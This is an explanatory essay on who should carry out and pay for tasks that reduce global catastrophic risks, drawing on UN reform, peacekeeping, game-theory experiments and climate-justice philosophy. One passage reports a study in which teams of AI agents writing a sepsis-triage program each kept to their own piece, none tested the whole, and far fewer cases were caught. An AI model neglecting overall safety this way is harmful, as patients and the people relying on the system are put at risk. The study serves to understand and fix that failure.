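# Assigning responsibility for reducing catastrophic risks: who does what, who pays, and how to enlist those no one can compel

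## Why a proposal must say who does what and who pays

A global catastrophic risk is an event or process that could severely harm humanity worldwide. Examples include runaway climate warming, a pandemic that overwhelms every health service, nuclear war, and the loss of human control over a highly capable AI system. Governments, researchers and charities have written a great many plans for reducing such risks. Many stall, often because nobody in particular has the job of carrying them out or the money to do it.

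In *How to Save the World*, published by the United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK) in 2019, the Oxford-based United Nations (UN) specialist Sam Daws wrote that a credible solution makes clear which actor is to implement each part of it and "where the commensurate resources will come from". Together First, a campaign UNA-UK had co-founded to collect workable ideas for managing global risks, had asked him why earlier reforms had achieved so little.

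A task is a separable piece of a solution, such as detecting an outbreak or inspecting a laboratory. The implementing actor is the body a plan names to carry out a task.

### Nobody can receive the plan and carry it out

Within a single country, a planner can sometimes leave open who does what and who pays, because the government can pass a law, vote a budget and instruct an agency. There is no world government to do this. Daws describes a set of overlapping networks in which states, companies, cities and international organisations sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete. No hierarchy gives each of them a mandate, meaning the formal authority and instruction to carry out a task.

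Universal organisations such as the UN and the World Health Organization (WHO) come closest to a central authority. They can convene almost every state, and the norms they adopt have more legitimacy than those of any smaller club. But their power to compel is narrow. The UN Security Council can oblige states to apply sanctions, and can authorise force, when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The World Trade Organization settles disputes among countries that choose to stay in it. On climate change, as on most other matters related to catastrophic risk, states cooperate voluntarily and can do little to a laggard beyond embarrassing it. The negotiators of the recent pandemic agreement made this limit explicit. Nothing in their draft gave WHO authority to "direct, order, alter or prescribe national laws or policies", according to a WHO press release quoted by the Irish news site Gript.

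Sovereign states can tax, legislate, and run the police and armed forces, which are the powers a plan usually needs. They sometimes pool these powers in a larger body or pass them down to local authorities, but they keep the right to take them back. However, a state cannot bind its neighbours, and each has some reason to let the others bear the cost.

A regional body is an organisation of neighbouring states, such as the European Union or the African Union. Some can place legal obligations on their members, which most organisations open to all states cannot, but they have no such power over non-members.

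The remaining actors are non-state actors: companies, charities, scientific institutions and, in climate policy, cities and provinces. Plans depend heavily on them, since companies build AI models and manufacture vaccines, and scientists can recognize a dangerous experiment. Yet no global body can give them orders. A business may take guidance from the UN's 2030 development goals, as Daws notes, but only a state, or sometimes a regional body, can make that guidance binding, and anyone else has to give the business a reason to follow it.

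Organizations can cooperate without one of them being in command. In March 2019 the UN's environment programme launched an online platform for monitoring the world's fresh water. Google contributed satellite data and computing, the European Commission contributed data analysis, and the UN programme contributed the science. None of the three could have ordered the others to take part, but each had a defined task that suited it.

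A plan addressed to "the international community" makes no one responsible for acting on it. Daws concludes that sweeping reforms with no path to political adoption will not be carried out.

The rule takes up one line in a report of ten observations, and the other nine show what Daws thought the rule could and could not do. The central observation is that solutions do not mirror risks: states have already agreed roadmaps for most of the dangers, but conflict over interests, priorities and money holds them up. The rule itself comes under the second, that there is no single system of global governance to reform. Proposals meant to take effect by about 2030 should build on the existing roadmaps. Institutions praise prevention but have little incentive to practise it. Useful strategies already exist for conflict, poverty and inequality, which make the main risks worse. Unforeseen risks are a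 reason to keep international institutions in working order now. Much relevant work goes unnoticed because diplomats rarely use the words "catastrophic risk" or "global governance". Whether a proposal is adopted depends partly on its backers' standing and their skill as advocates. The available tools differ greatly from one risk to the next. Political will can change when campaigners, officials and sympathetic states work on it together.

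Daws's argument rests on his three decades of work around the UN, including a post under Secretary-General Kofi Annan, rather than on a systematic comparison of proposals that named actors and budgets with proposals that did not. The report does contain two cases that lend it some support. In 2011 WHO's member states adopted a framework for sharing samples of pandemic influenza viruses and the resulting benefits. Daws calls it a breakthrough, but by 2019 it had not raised enough money for full implementation. By contrast, the members of the chemical weapons watchdog, the OPCW, gave its director-general the task of identifying who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, and a budget for it.

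### Peacekeepers and prize entrants

The UN had learned the same lesson from its peacekeepers' failure to prevent massacres in Rwanda and at Srebrenica in the 1990s. Annan asked a panel under Lakhdar Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, to examine what was wrong with peace operations. The panel's findings appeared in the United Nations' *Comprehensive review of the whole question of peacekeeping operations* (2000), one premise of which was that the Security Council's mandates must be clear, credible and adequately resourced.

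The panel found that Council members often agree on vague mandates to reach consensus. Different parts of the mission then interpret the mandate differently, and local fighters take encouragement if they sense that the Council is half-hearted. When seeking money and troops, UN staff were tempted to ask for the force they thought the Council would accept rather than the force the job required. The panel warned that this set the mission up to fail and the staff up to take the blame.

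The panel recommended that the Council leave a resolution in draft until member states had firmly committed the troops. It supported protecting civilians, but applied the same reasoning to that goal. Hundreds of thousands of people in mission areas were at risk, and the forces then deployed could have protected only a small fraction of them. The panel therefore argued that any mandate to protect civilians had to come with the specific resources to do it, including money and staff.

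The Security Council accepted the principle within three months, resolving unanimously to give missions clear, credible and achievable mandates, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Responding to ‘Brahimi Report,’ Adopts Wide-Ranging Resolution on Peacekeeping Operations* (2000). The General Assembly, however, increasingly asked for new work without new money. More than 15 per cent of its resolutions in 2024 called for new activities "within existing resources", and such resolutions were over four times more prevalent than in 2000, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025). These figures cover the Assembly, not the Council, so they don't measure peacekeeping mandates, but they do suggest that the principle is much easier to endorse than to follow. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Assembly in August 2025 that "we cannot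 expect far greater impact without the means to deliver", as quoted in Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025).

A private foundation set a similar test for entrants to a contest. In November 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation (2016), based in Stockholm, offered US$5 million for new models of global cooperation. The contest, later called the New Shape Prize, drew 2,702 entries, according to Kyle Evanoff of the Council on Foreign Relations. The rules, given in AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017*, required entrants to define what each component of their model would do, what it would be responsible for and how much decision-making power it would have.

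Judges then applied seven criteria. One required a way to ensure that decisions were carried out. Another required enough people and materials, financed equitably. The other five covered the good of all humankind, decisions without crippling delay, security from war, room for revision, and accountability. The model also had to be acceptable to major states in the foreseeable future, which ruled out a design that assumed a world government would exist to run it.

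The prize is weaker support for the rule than the Brahimi panel's view. The foundation behind the prize also paid for Daws's work, so the two do not support the rule independently. The panel reached its view separately, based on missions that had failed.

### What practitioners found missing

People who work on these risks describe gaps of the same kind. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people whose work touched on the governance of AI or biotechnology. The interviewees included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and civil society. The interviews ran from late 2019 into 2020, some just before the Covid-19 pandemic and some in its first months.

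Someone who writes AI policy was asked what would happen in a large international crisis involving AI, and was not sure what the response would be. That answer predates today's AI systems, but as far as this person knew, no one had the job of responding.

Steady funding was also lacking. An epidemiologist who had advised governments said that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to secure money year after year because budget-makers treat each emergency as a freak event. Another interviewee said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for "preparedness" money, the treasury asks what the word means and what return it will get. The ministry has no standard definition to offer, so the work goes unfunded.

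Even well-funded agencies may have little reason to look ahead. One international civil servant believes that staff at WHO and the World Bank respond to member states' instructions, the news cycle, and rival agencies competing for budgets. These pressures do not reward staff for paying attention to disasters that have not happened.

Nathan and Hyams found their sixteen participants through personal contacts and referrals, so the group cannot represent the whole profession, and they do not claim that it does. The study is more useful for distinguishing two kinds of failure. Some risks drop off the agenda almost by accident, because lawmakers are overstretched or no department is responsible for the topic. A proposal that names an actor and a budget can fix much of that. Other failures come from military rivalry, economic competition and politicians' focus on the next election. Naming an actor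 does not remove any of these causes, so a proposal that faces them must also explain how it will deal with the people who benefit from the present arrangement.

### Five questions for any assignment

Together, the rule and practitioners' complaints lead to five questions. Suppose a plan calls for "better oversight" of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

1. **Task.** What exactly must someone do? "Better oversight" is an aim. "Inspect each laboratory once a year against a published standard" is a task.
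2. **Actor.** Which body will do it? A health ministry, a regional agency and a scientific academy would each run the inspections differently.
3. **Authority.** What entitles that body to act? Inspectors need a law that lets them through the door, or the consent of the laboratory.
4. **Money.** Who pays for the inspectors, and will the payment recur next year?
5. **Incentive.** Why would the body do the work well, and why would the laboratory cooperate, when neither gains anything visible from an accident that never occurs?

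A good answer to one question does not make up for a missing answer to another. A ministry with full legal power but no inspectors cannot carry out inspections, and a rich foundation with no right of entry can enter only the laboratories that invite it. The Brahimi panel made much the same point about UN officials, whom it wanted to hold accountable for results only if they had the authority and resources the work required.

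### The case for leaving details open

Specific proposals have drawbacks. Naming an agency gives its rivals a reason to oppose the plan, and naming a sum gives finance ministries a figure to attack. If the chosen agency later loses its budget or its director, the plan may fail too. Diplomats often reach agreement because a text is vague, and the Brahimi panel itself conceded that vague compromises are useful in many cases.

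Some evidence supports this objection. In its 2025 review, the United Nations found that nearly half of its active mandates instruct a specific entity to do something. It warned that such instructions can overlook which parts of the organisation have the capacity to do the work, and so weaken the result. It asked member states to give the Secretary-General more freedom to assign tasks. Turf battles also tend to defeat grand designs. One expert whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed said of such designs that "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work".

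But the UN can leave the actor unnamed because its Secretary-General can assign the task later. Sovereign states have no equivalent official, so if a global plan doesn't name who will act, probably no one will be named later. The review was much stricter about funding than about naming actors. It asked states to stop adding tasks unless they also supplied resources or cut other work.

It is better for a proposal to give provisional answers about who does what and who pays. The UN General Assembly adopted a procedure of this kind for its own mandates in March 2026. Its resolution, *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), requires whoever proposes a new mandate to supply a short concept note that gives, among other things, a lead body for implementation, an indication of the cost, and a timetable. The note is for information and does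 not bind negotiators. New mandates are also to include a review clause, and the Assembly encourages a review every three to five years. The resolution passed by 168 votes to 4, with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua against, according to UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026).

The text promises that mandates will have resources, but weakens that promise by encouraging the Secretary-General to absorb costs within existing resources "where appropriate". Many unfunded mandates began this way. Still, critics can correct a proposal more easily when it gives a rough cost and provisionally names who is responsible, and a review clause sets a date for making corrections.

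States can deliberately leave part of an agreement unfinished if they make someone responsible for completing it. When the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, considered the pandemic agreement in May 2025, some of the text was unfinished. The resolution, which The World and Japan Database (2025) reproduces, gave the remaining work to a group open to all states, with two co-chairs and four vice-chairs, one from each WHO region. It required the group to finish before the first meeting of the agreement's parties. A plan can probably postpone an answer safely only if it names a group to supply the answer and sets a deadline.

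## Split the solution into tasks and see how each one can fail

A plan to prevent pandemics includes four very different jobs. Someone must notice outbreaks early, and since a new disease can emerge anywhere, the world is only as safe as the country that watches least carefully. Someone must develop a vaccine, and a good one from a single laboratory may be enough. Factories must make the doses, and each factory's output adds to the total. Enough people must take the vaccine, because the disease keeps circulating below a certain level of coverage. A plan that assigns all four jobs to "member states" will probably get only some of them done.

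These jobs differ in how separate efforts combine. In the formulas below, q is each actor's effort and Q is the result everyone enjoys.

| Type of task | Formula | Example | Who does it, or would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Q = sum of q | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Every state, to a target it sets for itself under the Paris Agreement |
| Weakest-link | Q = min q | Eradicating smallpox | The health services of each infected country, with WHO coordinating |
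| Best-shot | Q = max q | Deflecting an asteroid | One space agency, most likely NASA |
| Threshold | Benefit only if the sum of q reaches T | Keeping warming below the point at which a polar ice sheet collapses | The same states that cut emissions, with no agreed shares |

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the terms "weakest-link" and "best-shot" in 1983. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985) is a short correction that restates the minimum formula. Scott Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies the same division to states and calls the three types aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. Emissions appear twice in the table because warming does two kinds of damage. Some grows gradually with every tonne, and some may arrive suddenly once the total passes a limit.

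A planner can usually classify a task by imagining that one participant does nothing. If the result shrinks by that participant's share, the task is additive. If the whole result is lost, it is a weakest-link task. If nothing changes as long as somebody else acts, it is a best-shot task. If the task has a threshold, the effect depends on how close the total already is to T.

### Additive tasks and free riding

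Free riding means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, built this temptation into a game for groups of ten students. A player could buy a poker chip for €0.10, and each chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. The group received €0.50 for every €0.10 spent, but the buyer got back only half the price. If all ten players bought their full allowance of ten chips, each would spend €1 and receive €5. But any one player could do slightly better by buying nothing and collecting on the others' chips.

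A state that cuts its emissions is in much the same position, since it bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. The Paris Agreement does not change this, because it lets each state choose its own target.

AI companies have a similar reason to hold back on safety research, because the company that does the research pays for it and its rivals can then use the findings. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply for this reason, and that public grants remain essential. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the same reasoning to preparation for AI accidents. A company that slows its development or keeps emergency capacity on standby bears the cost, while the benefit spreads across society. Both arguments rest on economic theory, and neither paper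 measures the shortfall.

### Smallpox and the weakest laboratory

Smallpox could return from any country where it survived. When WHO began an intensified campaign against it in 1967, the disease was still endemic in about thirty countries. Europe and North America had already eliminated it, but travellers sometimes brought it back. The endemic countries' health services did most of the work of finding cases and vaccinating the people around them, while WHO coordinated and other states sent vaccine, money and specialists. Other countries remained at risk until Somalia, where the last natural infection occurred in 1977, had eliminated the disease.

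After that, the weakest link was a laboratory. In 1978 a photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox, and the virus had probably escaped from a laboratory in the same building. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or handed them over. Only two, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus today.

Some arithmetic shows why it makes sense both to help the weakest participant and to reduce the number of participants. Suppose five laboratories hold a dangerous virus, and each has a 0.99 probability of avoiding an accident for a year. If accidents at different laboratories are independent, the probability that all five avoid one is the product of the five probabilities.

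| Situation | Calculation | Chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.99 | 0.99^5 | 0.951 |
| One manages only 0.80 | 0.99^4 × 0.80 | 0.768 |
| The other four improve to 0.999 | 0.999^4 × 0.80 | 0.797 |
| The weak one improves to 0.99 instead | 0.99^5 | 0.951 |
| Only two laboratories, both at 0.99 | 0.99^2 | 0.980 |

Cutting the accident rate at the four good laboratories by nine tenths raises the chance of a safe year by less than 0.03. Bringing the weak laboratory up to the ordinary standard raises it by 0.18, and is probably cheaper too. The good laboratories have almost no room left to improve, and even if they were perfect, the chance of a safe year could not rise above 0.80 unless the weak one improved.

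This product rule is a softer form of the weakest link. Under the strict formula, Q = min q, improvements at the other four laboratories would achieve nothing, whereas here they achieve a little. Most real safety systems are probably closer to the softer form. In both cases, the practical advice is to spend on the weakest participant first.

Weakest-link tasks leave little room for free riding, because a participant who slacks reduces its own benefit along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in a laboratory game in which players moved one after another. As theory predicted, free riding was lowest in weakest-link tasks and highest in best-shot tasks. So when a weakest-link task fails, it makes sense to check whether the participant at fault was able to do the job before assuming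 it was unwilling.

### Asteroids and the volunteer's dilemma

Deflecting an asteroid looks like the easiest kind of task to assign, because one successful mission protects everyone. In a promising early test in September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

Two groups, both endorsed by the UN General Assembly in 2013, handle the preparation. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and space agencies that find and track asteroids. In the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, space agencies plan how they might respond. In early 2025 the network issued a warning about the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 per cent before further observations brought it close to zero. But neither group can order a launch. NASA is the obvious candidate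 to launch a mission, but other agencies could also try, so each has some reason to wait for another to pay.

The German sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. There are n actors. If at least one of them acts, everyone receives a benefit U. Each actor who acts pays a cost K, which is smaller than U. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gives the solution for actors who cannot coordinate and who all behave alike:

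1. An actor who volunteers ends up with U − K, whatever the others do.
2. An actor who waits gets U only if at least one of the other n − 1 actors steps in. If each of them holds back with probability q, the chance that somebody steps in is 1 − q^(n−1). Waiting is therefore worth U × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average.
3. If one option were worth more, everyone would choose it, and it would then stop being the better option. The situation is stable only when the two are equal: U − K = U × (1 − q^(n−1)). This simplifies to q^(n−1) = K/U, so q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1)).
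4. The chance that all n actors hold back is q^n, which equals (K/U)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose acting costs a tenth of what each actor stands to gain, so that K/U = 0.1. With two possible volunteers, the chance that nobody acts is 0.1^2, or 1 per cent. With ten, it is 0.1^(10/9), or 7.7 per cent, and it approaches 10 per cent as the group grows. Adding capable actors makes the outcome worse because each one relies more on the rest. Each holds back 10 per cent of the time in a group of two and 77 per cent of the time in a group of ten.

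Naming one actor removes the gamble. If everyone expects NASA to launch, the other agencies can stand down, and NASA's best choice is to launch, since U − K is better than nothing. No actor does worse than in the gamble, where each one's average payoff is only U − K because waiting is worth no more than volunteering. The named provider still gets U − K, and everyone else gets the full U. This assumes that the named actor gains more than it spends. If it doesn't, the others will have to pay it.

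Whom the plan names also matters. Diekmann had 328 students in Mannheim play a version of the game in which acting cost some players more than others. In pairs, players mostly left the job to whoever had the lower cost. When acting cost one player 10 points and the other 50, only 5 per cent of the low-cost players held back, compared with 81 per cent of the high-cost players. But in groups of five, where the cost difference was also smaller (40 points against 50), 70 per cent of the low-cost players held back. An obvious candidate may therefore be enough when there are two capable actors, but a plan should not count on it when there are several.

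Later experiments cast doubt on the prediction that larger groups fail more often. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the formula predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) found no steady trend in either direction across groups of 3 to about 100. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter hired more than 2,000 people online for a real job, labelling hate speech. They then asked each team for one volunteer to do a second round, with a bonus for the whole team if anyone agreed. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter in an additional experiment in which workers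 knew that the extra round served no purpose beyond the money.

People volunteer more readily than the formula implies, particularly when the work seems worthwhile, so the 7.7 per cent is not a forecast. But the workplace figures still support naming someone to do the job. If workers decide independently, about one in ten three-person teams will have no volunteer, and in a team of 300, more than 150 people will do a job that needs only one. Few states or agencies can deflect an asteroid, so the team of three is the closer comparison, and a one-in-ten chance of no launch would be intolerable.

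Something similar happens in teams of AI agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI systems to write a program for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where catching more cases meant spending more money. Either a single agent did the work, or a manager and eight coders running on the same model shared it. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by one agent. With two less capable models, the gap was about five points or less. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help. Only combining a designated safety lead with a written safety specification reliably helped across the models.

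The agents mostly kept to the piece of work the manager had given them, so often none of them tested the whole program or fixed the failures that appeared. This is not quite the cause Diekmann described, because the agents were not trying to spare themselves effort. A human organisation can fail in the same way even if everyone in it is willing to help.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

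A threshold can make cooperation easier. Barrett and Dannenberg added one to their poker-chip game. Every player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips, an average of 15 each. The cheap chips totaled only 100, so the group also had to buy some of the additional chips, which cost €1 each and were limited to ten per player. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount for themselves, but neither was binding.

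When the threshold was exactly 150, players had almost no opportunity to free ride. If nine players had bought 15 chips each, the tenth could save €6 by buying none, but would then lose €15. Eight of the ten groups reached the target, and groups bought 150.9 chips on average. In both groups that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

In another version, a computerised wheel picked the threshold at random from between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips. Within that range, an extra €1 chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to the buyer (1 per cent of €15), plus the usual €0.05, so the buyer paid €1 for €0.20. The ten players together gained €2, so buying the chip still benefited the group, but the game had become an ordinary free-riding problem.

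Contributions fell sharply, to an average of 77.2 chips per group. Nine of the ten groups faced certain disaster, and the tenth faced a 93 per cent chance of it. These players had proposed higher targets than players who knew the threshold, but 82 per cent of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. When the threshold was 150 and the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

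Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty the players could tolerate. Not buying an expensive chip saves a player €0.95, its price minus the €0.05 return. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, each missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 1/W, which costs the player €15/W on average. Buying is worthwhile only if 15/W is at least 0.95, so W can be at most 15.8.

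The results, from 500 students, fitted this calculation closely:

| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Reducing the width of the range from 30 to 20 did not save any group, so better science may do little for cooperation until it becomes very precise.

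Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) found a milder effect in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They had 240 students and others at an Australian university play a ten-round game in groups of six. Nine out of ten groups raised the $120 they needed when they knew the threshold. Only three out of ten raised that much when the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, although average contributions fell only from $119 to about $101. Seven out of ten succeeded when a warning halfway through the game narrowed the range to $108–132, but with so few groups, that improvement could have been due to chance.

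The same team then recruited 750 adults online for Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Uncertainty about the threshold did not significantly reduce contributions when reaching the expected threshold took half of the group's money. When it took three quarters, 28 per cent of groups raised the expected amount under uncertainty, compared with 64 per cent when they knew the threshold exactly. Groups can therefore miss a demanding target even without scientific uncertainty.

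Most of these players were students who stood to lose only a few euros or dollars, and each version of a game often had only ten groups. Barrett and Dannenberg's players were equally rich, faced the same loss and played for real only once, whereas states differ enormously in wealth and exposure, negotiate for decades, and answer to voters and industries at home. Hurlstone and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to match the numbers in such games to the real climate problem, so the cut-off of 15.8 has no meaning outside the game. The underlying logic is more likely to apply elsewhere. When the threshold is uncertain, no single contribution is likely to be decisive, so each actor has less reason to make one.

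That logic may apply to AI, where developers disagree about which capabilities would be dangerous. Mengesha argues that each company invests too little in precautions because of this disagreement and because it doesn't know how other companies would respond. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI companies. Mengesha also blames uncertainty about the consequences of crossing a threshold, but that kind of uncertainty made no difference to Barrett and Dannenberg's players.

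### An assignment to fit each type

An additive task needs quotas. Each large contributor should have a stated share, somebody should measure whether it delivers, and it should face a penalty if it falls short. Without a penalty, a quota doesn't change the incentive to free ride. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it, so a country that stays out to save money loses some of its market.

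For a weakest-link task, the plan should identify the worst performer, find out whether it lacks training, equipment or money, and help it get what it needs. Equal quotas work poorly because they direct effort to participants who are already doing well. Where possible, the plan should also reduce the number of participants who could fail, as governments did with the smallpox laboratories.

For a best-shot task, the plan should name one provider, preferably the actor that can do the job at the lowest cost to itself, and settle how the others will share that cost. The plan also needs a backup, because a launch can fail.

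Tasks with a threshold are harder to handle. If scientists can locate the threshold precisely and the total is affordable, it may be enough to divide the total into shares and publish them, because the whole effort then fails if anyone falls short. Usually scientists can't be that precise, and it is safer to choose a cautious target and treat the task as additive, with quotas and consequences for missing them, than to hope that fear of disaster will keep everyone in line.

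Many proposals contain more than one type of task. In the plan for laboratory oversight, one scientific academy can write the safety standard for everyone, but every laboratory has to meet it. The plan therefore needs a named author for the standard and an inspector who spends the most time at the laboratory with the worst record.

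## Choose an actor for each task

The laboratory inspector in that plan could work for a health ministry, a scientific academy or an international agency. Planners can defend their choice on six grounds: the actor caused the risk, benefits from it, can act, has legal authority, has the relevant knowledge, or is accepted by the people affected.

Philosophers have debated several of these grounds for decades, mostly in connection with poverty and climate change. In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the political theorist David Miller asked who has "remedial responsibility" for a bad situation, meaning a special obligation to fix it that others do not share equally.

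### Doing the task and paying for it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* separates four questions that plans often treat as one: who should cut emissions or build the sea walls, who should bear the cost, who should make sure that everyone else complies, and what kinds of actor can have such duties. On the last question, Bourban's *Mitigation Duties* considers cities, the World Trade Organization and the big fossil fuel companies as well as individuals and states.

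The actor that does the work need not be the one that pays for it. A developing country may be the right place to build solar plants instead of coal plants, while richer countries cover the extra cost. The duty to do the work can also depend on the funding, since the developing country might have a duty to build the plants only if it receives the money.

In the 1980s, the political philosopher Robert Goodin made a related distinction between blame responsibility and task responsibility. Blame responsibility concerns who did wrong in the past. Task responsibility means that it is someone's job to see that a thing gets done, in person or by supervising others. A lifeguard has task responsibility for every swimmer, including one who ignored the red flag. This distinction lets planners assign work without first settling who is guilty, which could take years. But people who face no penalty for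 the trouble they cause have less reason to avoid causing it, so the town may still want to fine the swimmer.

Ability, authority, knowledge and acceptance are mostly reasons to give an actor the task, whereas causation and benefit mostly bear on who should pay.

### Causing the risk or benefiting from it

If a factory poisons a river, its owner should clean up the river or compensate the people downstream. This is fair to the victims, and it gives other factory owners a reason to be careful.

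The principle fails when whoever caused the harm cannot repair it. The Soviet Union ran the Chernobyl nuclear plant, where a reactor exploded in 1986. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Ukraine was left with the destroyed reactor and could not afford to enclose it. More than forty countries, most of which had nothing to do with the accident, helped pay for the steel arch that now covers the reactor.

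Many of the people whose emissions contributed to climate change are dead, but *Global Justice and Climate Change* (Miller 2008), a published lecture, argues that their nations can still be held responsible because nations outlive their members. Citizens of an industrial country still enjoy what past emissions helped to build, much as a man prolongs an injustice by keeping a picture he knows his grandfather stole. Miller takes 1985 as the rough date by which the danger was common knowledge. People who emitted before then don't deserve blame, but ignorance doesn't fully excuse them, since a factory owner who unknowingly poisons a river normally still has to clean it up.

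Miller nevertheless doubts that historic responsibility can count for much. By Miller's estimate, emissions up to 1985 would have warmed the planet by no more than 1°C on their own, and the worst harm comes from adding later emissions to them. If ten travellers load their bags onto one camel until it collapses, all ten share the responsibility, regardless of who loaded first, because they could all foresee the collapse. Early emitters, however, could not foresee the harm, and their successors could have cut back.

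Joseph Chan, who commented on the lecture, offered a different analogy. Two groups reach the outside world by a fallen tree trunk across a ravine. One has crossed it for years to trade, while the other has crossed it only to get medical help. When the second group starts trading too, the trunk turns out to be worn and needs replacing. Chan thinks the first group should pay most of the cost. Miller answers that this assumes every crossing weakens the trunk a little, whereas early emissions may have done little damage by themselves.

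Climate science has since partly supported Chan's view. Warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, so an early tonne heats the planet about as much as a late one. But damage may accelerate as temperatures rise, so part of Miller's argument still holds. Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, concludes that the polluter-pays principle has considerable appeal but cannot fully determine who should bear the burden.

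Charging the people who benefit from emissions means that someone can still pay after the polluters have died. People alive today enjoy wealth that earlier emissions produced, so it may be fair to ask them to pay even for emissions that were not theirs. Not having known about the harm also becomes a weaker excuse, because someone who gained enough from a harmful activity may be no worse off after paying for the damage. The strongest counterexample is a beneficiary who is still very poor, such as a farmer who gets a little electricity from a coal plant. A bill for climate damage could push the farmer below a decent standard of living.

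### Ability, authority, knowledge and acceptance

Ability comes closest to being a strict requirement, because someone who cannot do a task will leave it undone. NASA, for example, is the natural choice to deflect an asteroid. The main objection is that assigning tasks by ability ignores fault, so competent actors take on everyone's duties and careless ones learn that others will clean up after them. A government that builds a good outbreak laboratory may end up testing samples for neighbours that chose not to build one. Billing those neighbours would be better than leaving the samples untested.

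Legal authority is a reason to assign tasks to states, which also have legal duties to regulate companies. In *Agents of Justice*, Onora O'Neill describes a common assumption that states are the "primary agents" of justice and everyone else is secondary, and stresses what others can contribute when states are weak. In *Global justice*, O'Neill (2004) adds that nobody takes a right seriously unless someone has a matching obligation and can carry it out. When Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014, the three governments had the authority to isolate and treat patients but far too few doctors and beds. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières was running treatment centres there months before WHO declared an emergency.

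Authority also bears on who must make others comply. Simon Caney applies O'Neill's distinction between first-order and second-order responsibilities to climate change. A first-order responsibility is a duty to cut emissions, help people adapt, or pay for either. A second-order responsibility is a duty to make sure that others do these things, for example by taxing carbon or subsidising clean energy. Actors with the power to change other people's incentives are the natural candidates for second-order duties, but some powerful actors want the policy to fail. Fossil fuel and electricity companies have gone to considerable lengths to undermine climate measures, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also proposes a duty not to obstruct climate policy.

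The actor closest to a hazard usually knows the most about it, which is a reason to give that actor the task. An AI company sees the test results for its own model before any outsider does, and can act on them the same day. But the closest actor often has a conflict of interest. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, an aircraft they knew better than any official. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. A plan can require a company to share what it knows without letting it approve its own work.

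Whether people accept an actor can matter more than its money or skill. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria stopped vaccinating children against polio because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. WHO and its partners had the vaccine and the expertise, but many parents and local leaders did not trust them. Kano, the last state to hold out, resumed vaccination in 2004 with vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. But acceptance alone is not enough, as the UN's peacekeepers found at Srebrenica.

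### When the grounds conflict

The American philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999) that three ordinary ideas of fairness support the conclusion that rich industrial states should bear the initial cost of protecting the environment. These ideas are that those who did the damage should put it right, that those who have most should contribute most, and that nobody should have to pay before having enough for a decent life. The argument is strong when the ideas agree, but it is less helpful in deciding what to expect of a poor country that pollutes heavily or a rich one that has polluted little.

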